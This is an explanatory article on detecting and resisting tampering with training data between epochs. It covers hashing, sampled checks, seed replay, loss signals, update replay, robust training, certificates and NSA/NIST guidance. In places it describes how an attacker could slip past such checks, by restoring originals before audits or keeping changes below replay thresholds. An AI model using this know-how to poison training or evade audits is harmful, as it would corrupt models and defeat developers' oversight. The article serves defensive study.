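Developers usually check a dataset before training starts and then use it for hours or weeks. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and an attacker who tampers between epochs depends on it. But unlike in most poisoning attacks, a clean copy of the data existed when training began, so the defender only has to find out whether the data has changed, rather than judge whether an image looks suspicious.

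### Read-only data

The most direct remedy is to make the stored data read-only for the length of the run. The training program only needs to read the data, so this barely disrupts training. It stops a labelling contractor or anyone else with ordinary access to shared storage, but not an administrator, who can restore write permission. Read-only storage also doesn't protect copies in memory, where the 2023 attack takes place. A program can mark its own memory as read-only, but an attacker with the program's permissions can undo that.

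### Hashing the records

A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel value from 120 to 121 gives a completely different one. The defender calculates a code for every record before training and recalculates it when the program reads the record again.

Each code should cover the image, its label and its position in the dataset. If the defender only checks that each image's code appears somewhere on the list, every whole-image replacement will pass, because the new picture is also a genuine training image.

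The attacker must also be unable to edit the list of codes. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises developers to sign the original data cryptographically. It says anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision, and a signed ledger that only accepts additions should list all changes.

At 500 megabytes a second, hashing all of CIFAR-10's training images takes about a third of a second per epoch. A dataset of 100 terabytes would take one processor more than two days, so a developer might check only a sample. If the attacker has altered a share ρ of the records, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all intact is

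(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

With ρ at 5 per cent and n at 90, this is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent. Checking 90 records therefore finds at least one altered record with about 99 per cent probability, whether the dataset holds 33,112 images or a billion. Smaller shares require larger samples:

| Share of records altered | Records to check for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
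| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 9,209 |

Checking a random sample of the data fails against an attacker who needs to alter only a few records. A defender would have to check 49,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a single altered one.

Even tiny samples would eventually detect the iris attack, because the tampered share keeps growing. Suppose the attacker alters 5 per cent of the records after every epoch and the defender checks two records after each of the nine rounds. The chance of missing the tampering every time is 0.95 to the power 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 9), which is again 0.95⁹⁰. This takes only 18 checks, but the chance of detection by the third round is 46 per cent. Checking 90 records after each round would probably expose the attack after the first. The developer could then restore the data and return to the checkpoint saved before that round, losing little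 work.

All these figures hold only if the check reads the same copy of the data as the training program. If the attacker alters images in memory and the defender hashes the files on disk, every file will pass. An attacker who knows when the checks run could also restore the originals beforehand and alter them again afterwards. Checking records as the program loads them into each batch leaves the attacker much less time to do this, provided that the attacker can't predict which records the defender will check.

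Hashing doesn't detect poison that was in the data before the defender calculated the first hashes. It also misses changes to the weights or to the order of the examples. An attacker with the training program's permissions might disable the check. The NSA recommends processing data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas that isolate sensitive work from other software. Enclaves make the check harder to disable but require suitable hardware.

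### Checking augmented images

Augmentation complicates hashing because the image that reaches the network no longer matches the stored image's hash. The defender can hash the stored image before augmentation, but this leaves the augmentation step unchecked.

Recording random seeds lets a checker reproduce the random changes made to each image during training. A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose the program derives each image's seed from the run's main seed, the epoch and the record's number. A checker can then take the original of record 4,711, work out that it should have been flipped and cropped in a particular way in epoch 6, and repeat both steps. The result should match what the network received.

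The checker must use its own trusted copy of the augmentation code, since a malicious version would reproduce its own changes. With a trusted copy, this check would also expose the rotation backdoor. The check requires the program to save a hash of each augmented image, or of a sample, and to use library versions that produce identical pixels.

The NSA advises developers who permanently store augmented images to add each one as a new entry and document the changes. If a developer follows this rule, any overwritten original is a sign of error or tampering.

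### Signs in the training record

A developer who can't check the data directly may still notice the effects of tampering, for example by comparing the loss on the stored training data with the loss on a fixed set of trusted images kept elsewhere.

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on both the stored training data and a set of trusted images at the end of an epoch. The attacker then replaces 5 per cent of the training images, so that the labels for those images are wrong. If the network assigns each wrong label a probability of 0.1 per cent, the loss on those images is 6.9. The average loss on the stored data rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.54, before the network has learned anything from the new images. The loss on the trusted images is still 0.2, because the weights haven't changed.

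This comparison can distinguish changed data from an unstable learning rate, which would normally raise both losses. The program could also save the loss for each record. A record whose loss stays near 0.1 for several epochs and then jumps to 6.9 is worth inspecting. Both signals would be weaker for small patches, which leave most of the image and its label intact.

Falling confidence, the clearest effect of the iris attack, is another sign of tampering. The published falls are measured against a clean run, which a real developer usually does not have. But confidence normally rises during training, so a sustained fall on the trusted images would be suspicious, though a change in the training settings could also cause one.

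Tampering may also be detectable from the gradients with respect to the weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients pointed in different directions. The size difference was greater when they added the poison to an already trained model, because its gradients on clean data had become small. A network attacked after several clean epochs would be in a similar state. However, computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of computation, and the researchers knew which examples were poisoned.

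These signals work poorly against targeted attacks and backdoors, which leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The trusted set also has to be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which five defences that rely on trusted examples collapsed when less than 1 per cent of those examples were poisoned. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of poisoned images whose labels were still correct.

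*SAGE* is a method for finding such images when no clean original exists. It compares each training image with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In CIFAR-10 tests against three kinds of targeted attack, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. It could help with poison that entered before the first hash. For later tampering, comparing the images with their originals is simpler and more reliable.

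### Replaying part of the run

Replaying an update tests the whole training step, including changes in memory that a file check would miss. During training, the program saves the weights before and after an update, along with the record numbers and seeds for that batch. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Load the weights from before the update.
2. Rebuild the batch from the original data, using the recorded seeds.
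3. Carry out the update with a trusted copy of the code.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones.

If the attacker has altered 5 per cent of the images, a random batch of 32 contains at least one altered image 81 per cent of the time. Replaying three random updates raises the chance of including an altered image to over 99 per cent.

The result doesn't always match exactly, even in an honest run, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences after single updates to small networks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*.

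| Replay conditions | Largest distance between the weights |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, normal settings, same type of processor | about 0.000001 |
| float16, a 16-bit format | about 0.00007 |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | about 0.0006 |
| deterministic settings, same hardware and software | 0 |
| deterministic settings, different processor | about 0.000001 |

Suliman and colleagues studied data forging, in which a model's owner lies about the training data by replacing a batch in the training record with a different one that gives almost the same update. When existing methods forged a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the rounding noise with 32-bit numbers or float16, and 100 times with bfloat16. Forging a single example in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error could be as small as the noise.

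These results are encouraging for an auditor who suspects tampering, because the iris attacker does not try to imitate the original gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, a batch gradient that differs from the clean one by a vector of length 0.1 moves the weights 0.001 from their correct values, which is about a thousand times the largest 32-bit error in the table.

An attacker could try to stay below the auditor's threshold, but this would limit the effect on each update. If the auditor accepts a distance of up to 0.000001, tampering can move the weights by only about that much in one step. Many such changes could still add up, particularly if later training amplifies them.

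The threshold is hard to set when the auditor uses different hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who sets it at the noise level of one processor and then rejects an honest run from a different one. Developers who audit their own runs can often avoid this by using the original machine and deterministic settings, so that any difference is a reason to investigate. However, these settings slow training by switching off optimisations.

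Replay also requires storage. For the 5.7-million-weight CIFAR-10 network in the study, one set of 32-bit weights takes 23 megabytes, so saving it after each of 20,000 updates would take about 460 gigabytes. Saving the weights only around a random sample of updates would take much less space, but the attacker must not be able to predict the sample or edit the saved record. Replay also can't detect poison that was already in the original data.

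### Training methods that tolerate bad data

Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual examples. One version updates each weight with the median of the examples' gradients instead of their average, so a few extreme values have little effect. This is unreliable once most of the examples are altered, which happens in the fourth round of the heaviest iris runs.

Another version splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Altering one record can then affect only one vote. But the iris attacker picks records from the whole dataset. If the developer divided the 33,112 images among 100 models, a first round of 5 per cent would alter about 17 images in every part. Each model would also have only about 331 images to learn from.

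Hong and colleagues tested a method that limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The method halved the damage from random label flipping, the attack most similar to whole-image replacement. It also blocked a targeted attack with a single poisoned example, but did little against a strong attack on overall accuracy. The method was designed to protect privacy, and both the limit and the noise can make the model less accurate on clean data.

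Early stopping gives the network less time to memorise wrong labels. It suits between-epoch tampering because earlier checkpoints were trained on less altered data. A developer can keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on trusted images, though it may be undertrained. This won't help against a backdoor that doesn't affect the model's performance on those images.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. In the single-weight learner that estimates an average, a penalty of strength σ makes the estimate settle at the average of the incoming numbers divided by 1 + σ. If an attacker has shifted that average from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 reduces the error from 1 to 0.8. But if the data are clean and the true average is 4, the same penalty makes the estimate 3.2, which is 0.8 too low.

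### Certificates against dynamic attackers

Unlike these methods, a certificate proves that no attacker within stated limits can cause more than a certain amount of damage.

Most certificates cover only static attackers, who alter the data before training starts. The proof bounds the harm from training on any one dataset that such an attacker could have prepared. If a record is intact in epochs 1 to 3 and altered in epochs 4 to 10, no single dataset would produce the same run, so the proof doesn't apply. A dynamic attacker may also choose each alteration after seeing how training has gone.

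Bose and colleagues developed a general framework for dynamic attackers. At each step, the learner receives the attacker's example with probability ε and a genuine one otherwise. The attacker knows the current weights θ and can submit any example z within an allowed range. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm at those weights, θ′ the weights after the next update, and λ any function of the weights. The long-run average harm is at most the largest value, over all θ and z, of

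ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where E denotes the expected value. Over a long run, the changes in λ cancel, apart from its first and last values. The average of the whole expression is therefore the average harm, and if the expression can never exceed some limit, the average harm can't either. The skill lies in finding a λ that gives a low limit.

The single-weight learner shows how this works. Suppose the genuine numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker supplies 10 per cent of the numbers, each between −10 and 10. Let the harm be the squared error θ², and choose λ(θ) = 8θ². The attacker's best choice is 10 or −10, whichever has the same sign as θ, and the expression becomes

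−0.52θ² + 1.44|θ| + 0.87.

Its largest value is about 1.87, so no attacker within these limits can raise the long-run squared error above that. An attacker who always sends 10 raises the error to about 1.52, compared with 0.05 without an attack.

Bose and colleagues have worked out certificates only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They used these certificates to choose how much noise or regularisation to add as a defence. In two-class image tests with 1 to 5 per cent poisoning, the loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. They also reported that noise greatly reduced the error in estimating averages. This is surprising because independent noise can only increase the squared error if the attacker's inputs stay the same, so any benefit would have to come from changing how the attacker responds.

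They leave deep learning to future work. Even a certificate for deep networks would have to allow for far more altered data to cover the iris runs with the most tampering.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst possible attack exactly in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the altered data, every training update and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some variables, such as whether the attacker alters a given record, can only be 0 or 1. A solver searches for more harmful attacks while lowering a proven upper limit on the harm. When the most harmful attack found reaches that limit, it is the worst case.

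The method currently works only on very small problems. All the tests used a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Dataset | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers, not eyes) | 80 | used to test ways of speeding up the search, with 8 examples replaced |
| Diabetes | 320 | changing 50 target values prevented stable training |
| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | exact worst case for up to 5 wrong labels |

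With six or more wrong labels on Halfmoons, the solver ran out of time but still gave a valid upper limit. Earlier, faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0 per cent in these tests.

Sosnin and colleagues write that their setting includes dynamic attackers, but their equations give each record only one altered version. That version stays the same throughout training, so a record can't be clean in one epoch and altered in the next. A separate version for each epoch would fix this, but the four-epoch Iris problem would then need 320 possible altered records instead of 80, which would make the search harder. The certificate also holds only for one random seed and one order of the data.

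### Official guidance

The NSA's guidance comes close to addressing tampering between epochs. It tells developers to verify the database's certificate when they access the database for a training run, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. It also warns that data need protection against insiders from the moment they arrive. But a developer could follow this advice by checking only once, at the start of the run, and miss any tampering after the first epoch. Repeating the check whenever the program rereads the data would detect such tampering in stored files.

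The NSA also suggests that slow changes in performance are more likely to come from data drift, the natural change in the data that a working system receives, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is a poor guide during training, because an attacker can alter a little data after each epoch and let the changes build up.

The newest documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are unfinished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) sets out a draft classification of attacks and defences, including data poisoning, to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems and is accepting comments until 18 December 2026. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025),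 a separate guide to managing cybersecurity risks, is a preliminary draft that NIST lists as under review following public comments.
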